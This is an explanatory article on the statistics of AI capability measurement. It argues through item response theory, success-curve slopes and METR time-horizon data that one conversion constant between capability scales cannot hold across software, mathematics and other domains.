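# Why one conversion constant cannot translate AI capability scales across domains

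## Success curves, discrimination and what a conversion constant assumes

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) on several scales that have no common unit. A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a system solves. A time horizon, published by the Berkeley non-profit METR, is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per system.

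Forecasters often want to convert between these scales. A trend may be measured in index points while the practical question is about hours of work. With a rule of thumb such as "five index points equal one doubling of the time horizon", they can divide a change in index points by five to get the number of doublings. The five is a conversion constant, a fixed number that turns a change on one capability scale into a change on another.

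Whether one conversion constant can work for software, mathematics, cybersecurity and office work depends on how success rates fall as tasks get longer in each domain. Two domains may differ in level (how long a task AI systems can manage today), in slope (how sharply success drops as tasks get longer) or in rate of progress (how fast the manageable length grows). People who discuss AI progress often confuse these quantities, but some simple algebra can separate them.

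### The success curve and its midpoint

A success curve plots one AI system's probability of success on tasks from a single domain against the logarithm of the time skilled humans take to do each task. Running the system several times on each task gives an estimate of that probability. Time is on a logarithmic scale because tasks range from seconds to days, so doubling a task's length is a more meaningful change than adding a minute.

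*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the success curve as a system's expected success on a task drawn at random from a specified distribution, given that the task takes humans time t. The time horizon at a given success level is the task length at which the curve crosses that level, and h denotes the 50% time horizon from here on. The definition requires a curve that falls steadily, since otherwise it could cross 50% more than once.

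Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 software and research tasks that take humans from about a second to 30 hours. They collected more than 800 timed human attempts, defined each task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful ones, and ran each AI system about eight times per task. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, and its successor o3 had one of about 110. A 110-minute horizon means that o3 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take humans 110 minutes, however long o3 itself spends on them. The horizon is not an upper limit, since o3 also solved several tasks of more than four hours.

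To fit the curve, Kwa and colleagues work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1−P), where P is the probability of success. Even chances are log-odds of 0. A 73% chance is 1, an 80% chance is 1.39, an 88% chance is 2, and the corresponding failures have the same numbers with a minus sign. On this scale their success curve is a straight line:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. With β = 0.6, the approximate value for METR's software data, a system succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 23% of tasks four times as long. With β = 1.2, those figures drop to 23% and 8%. If β were zero, task length would not predict success.

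The slope also determines the gap between the 50% horizon and horizons at higher success rates. A system reaches 80% success on tasks that are 1.39/β doublings shorter than h. At β = 0.6, this is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The straight line above describes one system at a time. To compare how a general gain in capability changes the horizon in several domains, we need a scale that covers both systems and tasks. Item response theory has given educational testing such a scale for decades. If 200 students sit a 50-question exam, their raw percentages correct depend on which questions were on the paper, so psychometricians estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from which students answered which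 questions correctly.

The version that matters here is the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply it to AI systems and benchmark tasks in this form:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning the log-odds of success gained per unit of ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around this point. On a task with a = 4, a system half a unit below the difficulty succeeds 12% of the time, and one half a unit above it succeeds 88% of the time. With a = 1, the same two systems succeed 38% and 62% of the time. A task with a = 0 gives no information about ability.

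The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Doubling every θ and b while halving every a would leave every predicted probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore describe ability and difficulty as determined only up to a shift and a stretch, and tie the scale to human time to give it a meaning outside the model.

METR's line closely resembles the 2PL model, with differences that Kwa and colleagues explain. They replace the 2PL model's learned difficulty with the logarithm of human time, so a system's ability becomes the logarithm of its horizon. They also fit a slope for each AI system, whereas the 2PL model fits one for each task. These choices let them compute each system's horizon from its own results alone, while in item response theory a system's ability estimate can shift when other systems are added to the data. However, their method treats all tasks of equal length as equally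 hard.

To join the two descriptions, let difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

b = u + v·log₂ t

The offset u is the difficulty of a task of reference length, the length at which log₂ t is zero (one hour, if t is in hours). The difficulty per doubling, v, is how far difficulty rises when the human time doubles. Suppose too that all tasks in a domain share one discrimination a. Then

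log-odds of success = a(θ − u − v·log₂ t)

and two results follow. The log-odds fall by a·v with every doubling of t, so the slope of the success curve is

β = a·v

The horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so

log₂ h = (θ − u)/v

Under these assumptions, every system in a domain has the same slope, and systems differ only in the positions of their curves. This simplification is acceptable for METR's software tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curves. The version with one slope for all systems predicted held-out groups of tasks better than any other, including the one with a separate slope for each system.

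### What moves the horizon

The formula for β includes discrimination, a, but the formula for h does not. Increasing a makes success curves in the domain steeper around the same midpoints, so systems succeed more often on tasks below their horizons and less often on tasks above them, but the horizon grows no faster.

Difficulty per doubling, v, appears in both formulas. A larger v makes the success curve steeper and means that a given gain in ability doubles the horizon fewer times. It is the only one of the three domain parameters that affects growth.

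Changing the offset u shifts the curve sideways. With v = 0.25, raising u by one unit shortens the horizon by four doublings, a factor of 16, at any given ability, but the horizon still doubles just as often. If ability grows by one unit a year, a domain whose offset is one unit higher runs a year behind.

METR's cross-domain results look broadly like a case of differing offsets. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains but different absolute horizons, and in a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts the differences between domains at orders of magnitude. That gap is not, by itself, evidence about v. Trends described as "similar" could also have doubling times that differ enough to matter in a forecast.

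### Three constants that people confuse

Write g for the growth of ability in units per year. Three numbers then have "doubling" in their description.

| Quantity | Formula | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lost per doubling of task length (the slope) | β = a·v | One system, on tasks of many lengths |
| Doublings of the horizon per unit of ability | 1/v | Several systems, with their horizons and their positions on a shared ability scale |
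| Doublings of the horizon per year | g/v | Several systems, with their horizons and release dates |

The rule about five index points assumes that v = 5 index points per doubling. Neither a measured slope nor the yearly trend can confirm this value on its own, because the slope also depends on a, and the trend also depends on how fast ability has been growing.

Dividing one trend by another gives v for the domain in which the horizon was measured. If an index rises 15 points in a year while the software horizon doubles three times, v for software is five points per doubling. Using that value for another domain requires separate evidence.

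### Three domains with the same starting point

Suppose three domains share one ability, which starts at zero and grows by one unit a year. With task length in hours and every offset at zero, all three horizons begin at 60 minutes.

| Domain | a | v | Slope β | Doubling time | 50% horizon, start → one year on | 80% horizon, start → one year on | Success on a 4-hour task, start → one year on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
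| A | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 3 months | 1 h → 16 h | 12 min → 3.2 h | 23% → 77% |
| B | 4.8 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3 months | 1 h → 16 h | 27 min → 7.2 h | 8% → 92% |
| C | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 1 h → 4 h | 27 min → 1.8 h | 8% → 50% |

At the start, a system has the same horizon and slope in B and C, and the same chance of success on tasks of any given length. Testing that system alone cannot reveal that its successor a year later will handle 16-hour tasks in B but only 4-hour tasks in C. An evaluator needs at least two systems of different ability to see the difference.

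A and B show the opposite. The 50% horizon has grown sixteenfold in both, but on 4-hour tasks, systems in B go from near-certain failure to near-certain success, while those in A appear to improve less. Anyone who judged progress by the jump in a benchmark score would call B the faster domain, although the difference comes from B's higher discrimination.

A and C are the pair most likely to mislead someone who watches a fixed benchmark. Log-odds of success rise by 2.4 a year on every task in both domains, because a·g is the same, but that rise corresponds to four doublings in A and two in C.

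Suppose a forecaster measures four doublings per unit of ability in A and applies that figure to B and C as well. The forecast for B is correct, even though B has a different slope. The forecast for C is 16 hours after one year, when the true value is 4, and 256 hours after two years, when the true value is 16. The error compounds because v is in the exponent. An unaccounted-for offset would instead make the forecast wrong by the same factor every year.

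In the table, each domain's 80% horizon grows at the same rate as its 50% horizon because the slope stays constant as ability grows. In real data, Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, which is what a stable slope would produce.

### When doubling times agree

If a single ability drives all domains, horizons double at equal speed exactly when v is equal. Discrimination and offset can be anything.

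Domains may not share a single ability, though. AI developers choose what to train for, and skill at programming could grow faster than skill at operating a web browser. If each domain has its own ability, growing at its own rate g, two domains have the same doubling time when their ratios g/v are equal, even if their values of v differ. In the example, C would double every three months like A if the ability behind it grew by two units a year. A conversion constant taken from A would then also work in C, but only while the faster growth happened to offset the higher v, and a change in what developers train for could end that without warning.

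When a domain has its own ability scale, that scale can be stretched by any factor, which changes g and v by the same factor, so only g/v is observable. Calling v "equal" in two domains is therefore meaningful only if the same ability scale, in the same units, covers both. This is why it helps to look for evidence in attempts to fit many domains jointly, as well as in horizon trends measured one domain at a time.

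The linear relationship between log human time and difficulty is also an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian replace the line with a curve f that only has to keep rising, and they recover the horizon by inverting f to convert a system's ability into a task length. v then becomes the local slope of f. A small gain in ability doubles the horizon several times where f is nearly flat, but barely lengthens it where f is steep. A conversion constant can therefore fail between short and long tasks even within one domain.

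Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that claims about how big an advance was need an interval scale, on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. He finds no measure of AI capability that qualifies. If he is right, statements such as "this system was a bigger leap than the last" have no sound basis. A conversion constant requires somewhat less: a straight-line relation between an index and the logarithm of the horizon. Two scales could have this relation even if both distorted capability, provided the distortions matched. Whether they do is an empirical question, because nothing in the construction of either scale guarantees it.

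### Scatter among tasks of equal length

A shallow success curve can result from uneven tasks as well as from a low a or a low v. One two-hour task may be routine for an AI system and another far beyond it, and a curve that averages over both will be flatter than the curve for either.

Suppose a system's log-odds of success on a task of typical difficulty fall by 1.2 each time task length doubles. On a typical task half as long as the system's horizon, its log-odds are then 1.2, a 77% chance of success. Now suppose half the tasks of that length are easier by 3 log-odds units and half are harder by 3. Success rises only to 98.5% on the easier half, because there is little room above 77%, but falls to 14% on the harder half, so the average is 56%. If difficulty instead follows a bell curve with the same spread, the average is about 64%, which is what a slope of 0.6 per doubling would give.

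At the 50% horizon, the easy half of the tasks have a 95% chance of success and the hard half have a 5% chance, so the average stays at 50%. Any symmetric spread in difficulty gives the same average, so the horizon does not move. A lopsided spread, such as one with a long tail of nearly impossible tasks, would shift it.

Statisticians describe this effect as the difference between a conditional model, which holds the task or group fixed, and a marginal model, which averages over tasks or groups. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* sets out both for the logistic case. The marginal slope is approximately the conditional slope divided by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter in log-odds units. With σ = 3, the divisor is about 2.03, so a conditional slope of 1.2 becomes a marginal slope of about 0.59. Zeger and colleagues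 derived this approximation, and *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* applies it to differences between survey areas.

This scatter is less extreme than it may seem. At 1.2 log-odds per doubling of task length, 3 log-odds equal two and a half doublings, so a task one standard deviation harder than usual behaves like a typical task 5.7 times as long.

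There is good evidence that scatter in METR's data is large, but much less agreement on how large. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems. Repeated runs are further evidence. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if length were all that mattered and runs were independent, a system's attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The observed share is 83%, which suggests that systems tend to be either able or unable to do a given task. This consistency arises partly because some tasks are hard for every system and partly because particular systems are well or poorly suited to particular tasks. Both kinds of variation flatten the success curve.

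The 80% horizon depends heavily on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a 2PL model that gives each task a random departure from the difficulty its length would predict. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, he obtained an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss first took METR's figure to refer to typical tasks, but accepted a correction from Thomas Kwa of METR. Kwa explained that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length together, so its figure is closer in meaning to the one for randomly picked tasks. Barry, using his own Bayesian model, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss's model overstated the variation in difficulty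 because it included errors in human times that METR staff had estimated rather than measured.

Errors in task times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. In the exchange with Moss, Kwa expected slopes to rise if the analysis accounted for timing noise and for real differences between tasks. Unlike symmetric scatter in difficulty, timing noise can move the 50% point, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon lies near the upper edge of the task suite, Barry's rough correction lowered the 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though he warns that the correction is very uncertain.

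This complicates comparisons between domains. If one benchmark uses stopwatch times for fairly uniform tasks and another uses guessed times for varied tasks, the second will show a shallower slope even if a and v are identical. Domain A in the example above, with its slope of 0.6, could be domain B measured on a more uneven set of tasks. The doubling time would be unaffected if the scatter was symmetric and the same at every task length, but dividing β by v would give too low a value for a.

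A success curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's form with a slope of up to 0.69 log-odds per doubling of task length could come from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure per minute, provided that risk varies suitably between tasks. The curve for a single such task would fall by about 0.96 log-odds per doubling at its midpoint, and mixing tasks with different risks makes the combined curve less steep. Mixtures of tasks whose risks rise or fall during the task can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish these cases, but only under assumptions that Zhao says the existing data cannot verify.

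### Per doubling or per natural-log unit

Published slopes come in two conventions, and papers do not always say which one they follow. Nguyen and Fithian write the success curve with log₂ t, so their slope is per doubling. METR's formula has a plain "log", but the expression that METR gives for the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β), is correct only for natural logarithms. Its slope is the log-odds lost when a task becomes e times as long, about 2.72 times. Zhao states both forms and the factor between them:

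slope per doubling = ln 2 × slope per natural-log unit ≈ 0.693 × slope per natural-log unit

Comparing slopes in different units can create an apparent gap between domains where none exists. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is the same as 0.87 per natural-log unit, but a reader who overlooked the units would think one domain's curve was 44% steeper. Zhao's estimate for o3, from METR's first release of data, is 1.068 per natural-log unit, or 0.74 per doubling. Mistaking 1.068 for a per-doubling figure would put the 80% horizon at 41% of the 50% horizon, instead of the 27% given by the fitted curve.

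When a paper reports both the 50% and the 80% horizon, readers can calculate the slope per doubling without knowing which convention the paper uses for its own slope. The slope per doubling is 1.39 divided by the number of doublings between the two horizons. A fourfold gap gives 0.69, and a sixfold gap gives 0.54.

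## Software tasks: the reference curve and its uneven middle

METR first measured time horizons on software tasks, and comparisons with other domains usually start from those results. Software is also the easiest domain in which to test a conversion constant. If a fixed number of index points does not equal one doubling of the time horizon for both short and long software tasks, it cannot do so for every kind of work.

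### The tasks and their human times

The best-studied version of the software suite is Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are very short. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and five are machine-learning optimisation problems from RE-Bench. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

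METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, giving them the same instructions as the AI systems. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst among the longest tasks, and METR has timed people on only five of the 31 that should take eight hours or more.

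METR believes its task times are probably too long, because a contractor who is new to a project needs more time than someone who already works on it. An error by the same factor at every task length changes only the offset u, but if the factor grows with task length, v and the doubling time change too.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, fits this pattern. When it carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did METR's harder tasks. If they did,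 the error would grow with difficulty and could change the doubling time.

By 2026 the suite was also running out of hard tasks. Since May, METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November METR added tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. One new task asked AI systems to design evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from this round of testing. The 228-task curve describes self-contained work that a program can score, and work requiring judgement may not follow it.

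### Doubling times and the periods they cover

METR's January release gives several doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on which task suite METR used and the release dates of the AI systems it included.

| Systems released | Older suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with older-suite estimates for systems before 2023) |
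| 2023 to late 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting date changes the estimated doubling rate by a factor of 2.2 on the newer suite. If an index has risen by a steady 10 points a year, dividing by the doublings per year gives a conversion constant of 5.4 points per doubling with the longest window, 3.6 with the middle one and 2.4 with the shortest. Both trends have to come from the same period, and even then the constant may describe only that period.

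The results also depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed its testing software, but attributes only a small share of the difference to that. A 20% gap between two domains' doubling times is therefore no larger than the gap between two versions of the same software suite.

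These figures predate a correction in March 2026. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty that made success curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Horizons have doubled seven or eight times since the start of 2024, so a 20% cut, which is about a third of a doubling, would lengthen the doubling time by only roughly 4%.

Moss fitted all systems and tasks in a single model and obtained a doubling time of 4.3 months from the Time Horizon 1.1 data (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). This agrees with METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. He also found that the data cannot show whether the doubling time is constant. A trend with a constant doubling time and an accelerating trend fit the past equally well, but the constant trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the accelerating one in November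 2027.

### One slope per system or one slope for all

METR's published method fits a separate slope for each AI system. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The slopes cluster around 0.6 per doubling of task length. In Zhao's separate fits to ten of the strongest systems on Time Horizon 1.1, the slopes range from 0.42 to 0.70 after conversion from natural-log units, with a median of 0.58. When METR's Alexander Barry fitted one slope to all systems, the resulting 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 also implied a slope of about 0.58.

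If slopes really differ between systems, then the better system may depend on the length of the task. On the log-odds scale each success curve is a straight line, and two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Zhao's fits for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro give an example:

| System | Slope per doubling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a 16-hour task |
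|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 218 min | 55 min | 94% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 241 min | 42 min | 90% | 25% |

The curves for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 cross at about 150 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro does better on shorter tasks and GPT-5 on longer ones, so GPT-5 ranks first by 50% horizon and second by 80% horizon. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. In January, METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 117 to 480 minutes.

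When slopes differ, the number of doublings between two systems also depends on the success level. In Zhao's fits, the 50% horizon grows from 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4 to 664 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 2.7 doublings. The slope falls from 0.60 to 0.42, so the 80% horizon grows only from 20 to 67 minutes, or 1.7 doublings. Dividing the same gain in ability by each number of doublings would give two quite different conversion constants for the same pair of systems.

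The newest systems may not really have shallower curves. At a slope of 0.6, a system with a 12-hour horizon should complete 99.7% of one-minute tasks. In practice, AI systems sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial. A logistic fit gives each such failure a very low probability, and flattening the whole curve raises that probability, so these failures can make the fitted slope too shallow. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

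METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions shows how strong this effect is. Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This only improved its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The slope therefore rose from about 0.4 to at least 0.64, entirely because of altered results on tasks far below the 50% horizon.

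In Barry's comparison, predictions were best when all systems shared one slope. He first pulled each system's slope towards the average and found that predictions improved the more he pulled, so he made all the slopes equal. He tested the predictions by refitting each system's curve without its attempts at one task family, predicting those attempts, and repeating this for every family. Nguyen and Fithian compared shared and separate slopes again on later data, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

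The likely explanation is that fitting a separate slope for each system adds more noise than accuracy. Each system's slope rests on its results in about 80 families, many of which are so easy or so hard for that system that they provide little information about steepness. Pooling 20 or more systems gives a much firmer estimate. The systems' slopes may still differ, but the suite is too small to measure the differences usefully.

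The shared slope is also less sensitive to errors in human times, which matter most at the frontier. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours when the model has its own slope. When Barry applied a rough correction for timing errors, the shared-slope estimate fell by 6% to 7 hours 51 minutes, and the separate-slope estimate fell by 36% to 7 hours 38 minutes.

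If every model's success curve has the same slope, the curves cannot cross, and the number of doublings between two models is the same at 50% success as at 80%. This makes a conversion constant possible, but the constant could still be wrong because the formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

### A nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 26 AI systems, the latest of them Claude Mythos Preview. They replaced the straight line in their baseline, the shared-slope model, with a monotone spline, a smooth curve of joined cubic pieces that may flatten but never falls. All systems share the same spline, so it describes how difficulty depends on human time in general. Barry had earlier tried a separate spline for each system, which predicted worse than the shared-slope line. Nguyen and Fithian suspect this was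 because the systems didn't share a spline.

Their second model is an item-response model like the 2PL model, except that all tasks share one discrimination. It builds each task's difficulty b from three parts:

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here f is the spline. The family effect allows a group of related tasks to be harder or easier than their lengths would predict, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Both effects average zero, and their spread can vary with task length. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated runs by one system on the same task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian average over both effects to get a success curve, so the curve describes success on a new task from a new family.

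They tested the models with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the 79 families into five groups and predicting each group from a model fitted to the other four. They compared the predictions on four scores, two for overall accuracy and two for whether the 50% and 80% horizons fell in the right place, each under three ways of weighting the tasks. On average, both spline models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations of score and weighting. For most individual systems the difference was indistinguishable from zero, so the evidence for the spline models comes from the pooled results.

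The fitted spline is close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On this suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. A system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore gained much less ability than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

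The success rates show the same result. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's chance of success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. All seven chances differ less between a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon than they do across other jumps in the horizon, so almost two doublings on METR's plot can mean very little change in what a system can do.

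v is small in the flat stretch and larger outside it. Suppose, for illustration, that v is 0.05 ability units per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes and 0.25 above that. Someone who studied systems with horizons in the flat stretch would find a conversion constant of 20 doublings per unit of ability. If they applied it to a system that had just reached 30 minutes, they would forecast that a gain of half a unit brings ten doublings, to a horizon of 512 hours. The gain would actually bring two doublings, to 2 hours. The forecast would be wrong by a factor of 256, even though the domain, ability scale and discrimination are the same.

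The flat stretch may reflect software tasks in general or only METR's selection of them. Barry points out that about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the types of task common at a given length have a lot of influence. If the suite's 20-minute tasks suit AI systems unusually well, a larger suite might show no flat stretch. Either way, the flat stretch is a problem for forecasters who rely on METR's data.

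Assuming a straight line also does limited practical damage today. The spline mainly changes the estimates for GPT-4-generation systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the splines give almost the same success curves. The greater worry is tasks beyond the suite's range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly straight relation should continue for tasks longer than a day, and a model that assumes a straight line could not detect a change.

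### METR's plot as a measure of ability

Nguyen and Fithian call human completion time a strong predictor of difficulty on this suite, because difficulty rises with task length by more than it varies among tasks of the same length. Their criticism is limited to tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relation weakens and a doubling in length should not count the same as a doubling elsewhere.

They also found a result that partly vindicates METR's original plot. Their second model estimates each system's ability as well as its horizon. When they applied a single shift and rescaling to the frontier systems' abilities to match the logarithm of METR's horizons, the two sets of numbers almost coincided. The R² was 0.996, so the standard deviation of the remaining differences is only about 6% of the spread in METR's values. METR's horizons were visibly closer to these abilities than to the second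 model's own horizon estimates.

A system's position in METR's fit depends on its results across the whole suite. The flat stretch covers a limited part of the range, so the straight-line model still ranks and spaces the systems well, but it goes wrong in converting those positions into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the spline is right, METR's numbers for the affected systems are not really time horizons, though they are still useful measures of ability.

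A conversion constant is more plausible if it is used only to predict the horizons METR publishes. An index that tracks the same ability could convert to those horizons at a nearly constant rate, even across the flat stretch, because the horizons behave like ability on a stretched scale. The rate would still vary when converting to the length of tasks that systems actually complete half the time. A constant could therefore predict the next point on METR's plot quite accurately and still be wrong about which tasks the next system can do.

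### Risk of failure within a task

Some researchers have hoped to infer a mechanism from the slope. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's early data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, which would give each AI system a half-life like that of a radioactive element. Later fits by Fergus Hamilton and Ord pointed to a falling risk, and Ord concluded that AI systems become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

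The success curve cannot support this conclusion, because Zhao's mixtures of tasks with constant, rising or falling risks can all produce the same curve. High-risk tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, so the average risk appears to fall with length even when it is constant within every task.

Repeated runs can separate these cases if runs of the same task are independent and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Suppose the success curve has a slope of 0.55 per doubling and the tasks are at the 50% horizon. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 37% of the time if risk is constant within each task, 43% if accumulated risk grows with the square of the time, and 33% if risk falls during the task in one way that Zhao considers. With all three mixtures, a single run succeeds 50% of the time.

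Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any system. On the older suite, pairs of runs that METR had launched at different times suggested a rising risk for all five of the strongest systems. On Time Horizon 1.1, they did so for three of the five systems with enough such pairs. When the analysis included only tasks for which METR had timed people, the result disappeared for all ten of the strongest systems, so it may depend on how METR set the human times.

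Even a rising risk could have two explanations. Errors may accumulate as an AI system works, but this explanation assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task resembles a one-hour task, and METR has never tested the same task at several lengths. Alternatively, the difficulty of tasks for AI systems may just grow faster than the time people need to complete them.

Forecasters therefore cannot treat a slope of 0.6 as a known property of AI systems and apply it to other domains. The slope varies between task suites even for one system within software. Zhao's fits give GPT-5 a slope of 0.77 per doubling on the older suite of 170 tasks and 0.55 on Time Horizon 1.1.

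## Mathematics, programming contests and science questions: how an assumed slope distorts the growth rate

METR's slope of 0.6 comes from software tasks, but *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which METR published in July 2025, also uses it to estimate time horizons in other domains. The paper compares nine benchmarks, including contest mathematics, competitive programming and science questions. METR relied on public scores and ran almost no new experiments. For some benchmarks it had only one overall percentage per system, which cannot determine both a horizon and a slope, so it assumed a slope of 0.6. If the true slope is different, the estimated growth rate is also wrong.

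### From benchmark scores to time horizons

METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading systems and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It used the same logistic curve as for software and added a chance accuracy c, the probability of guessing the right answer. In the usual form of such a model,

probability of success = c + (1 − c)·L

where L is the logistic curve with horizon h and slope β. METR set c to zero for free-response questions and to 1/n for multiple-choice questions with n options. On a four-option question, a system at its horizon then scores 62.5%, because it solves half the questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. Without this correction, pure guessing would look like skill.

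When METR had results for individual questions or difficulty levels, it used maximum likelihood to find the horizon and slope that made each system's observed results most probable. When it had only an overall score, it fixed the slope, β, at 0.6 per doubling and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the actual one.

METR fitted a trend line of joined straight segments to only those systems whose horizon was longer than that of every earlier system. It calculated the doubling time from the part of that line within the benchmark's range of task lengths.

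METR tested the overall-score method on its own software suite. The resulting horizons were within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%. This shows that the method works when the slope is right. But 0.6 is the average slope of that suite, so the test cannot show whether 0.6 suits any other benchmark.

### Horizons of one to three hours, and rough human times

In mid-2025 the leading systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on the mathematics, programming and science benchmarks, and these horizons were doubling every 2 to 6 months. METR's software suite was in the middle of the group, so METR concluded that its software trend was probably not an outlier. Horizons for computer use were far shorter, and self-driving was improving more slowly.

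A range of 2 to 6 months in doubling time is wide for a single conversion constant. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 2 months doubles 12 times, while one that doubles every 6 months doubles 4 times. If two domains started with equal horizons, their horizons would then differ by a factor of 256. An index that rose 10 points a year over the same period would rise 1.7 points per doubling in the fast domain and 5 in the slow one.

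Some of this range may come from the human times, which are much rougher than those for METR's software tasks. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the comparison, supplied several of them himself.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, graded easy, medium or hard | The approximate median times Kwa had needed for similar problems while preparing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes |
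| MATH | Contest mathematics in five difficulty levels | Kwa's own attempts at 28 problems, 24 of them correct |
| Mock AIME | Practice versions of a US olympiad qualifying exam, with 15 questions in 180 minutes | A rule of thumb for dividing the 180 minutes between questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level multiple-choice questions in science | The average of two experts' time estimates, supplied with the benchmark |

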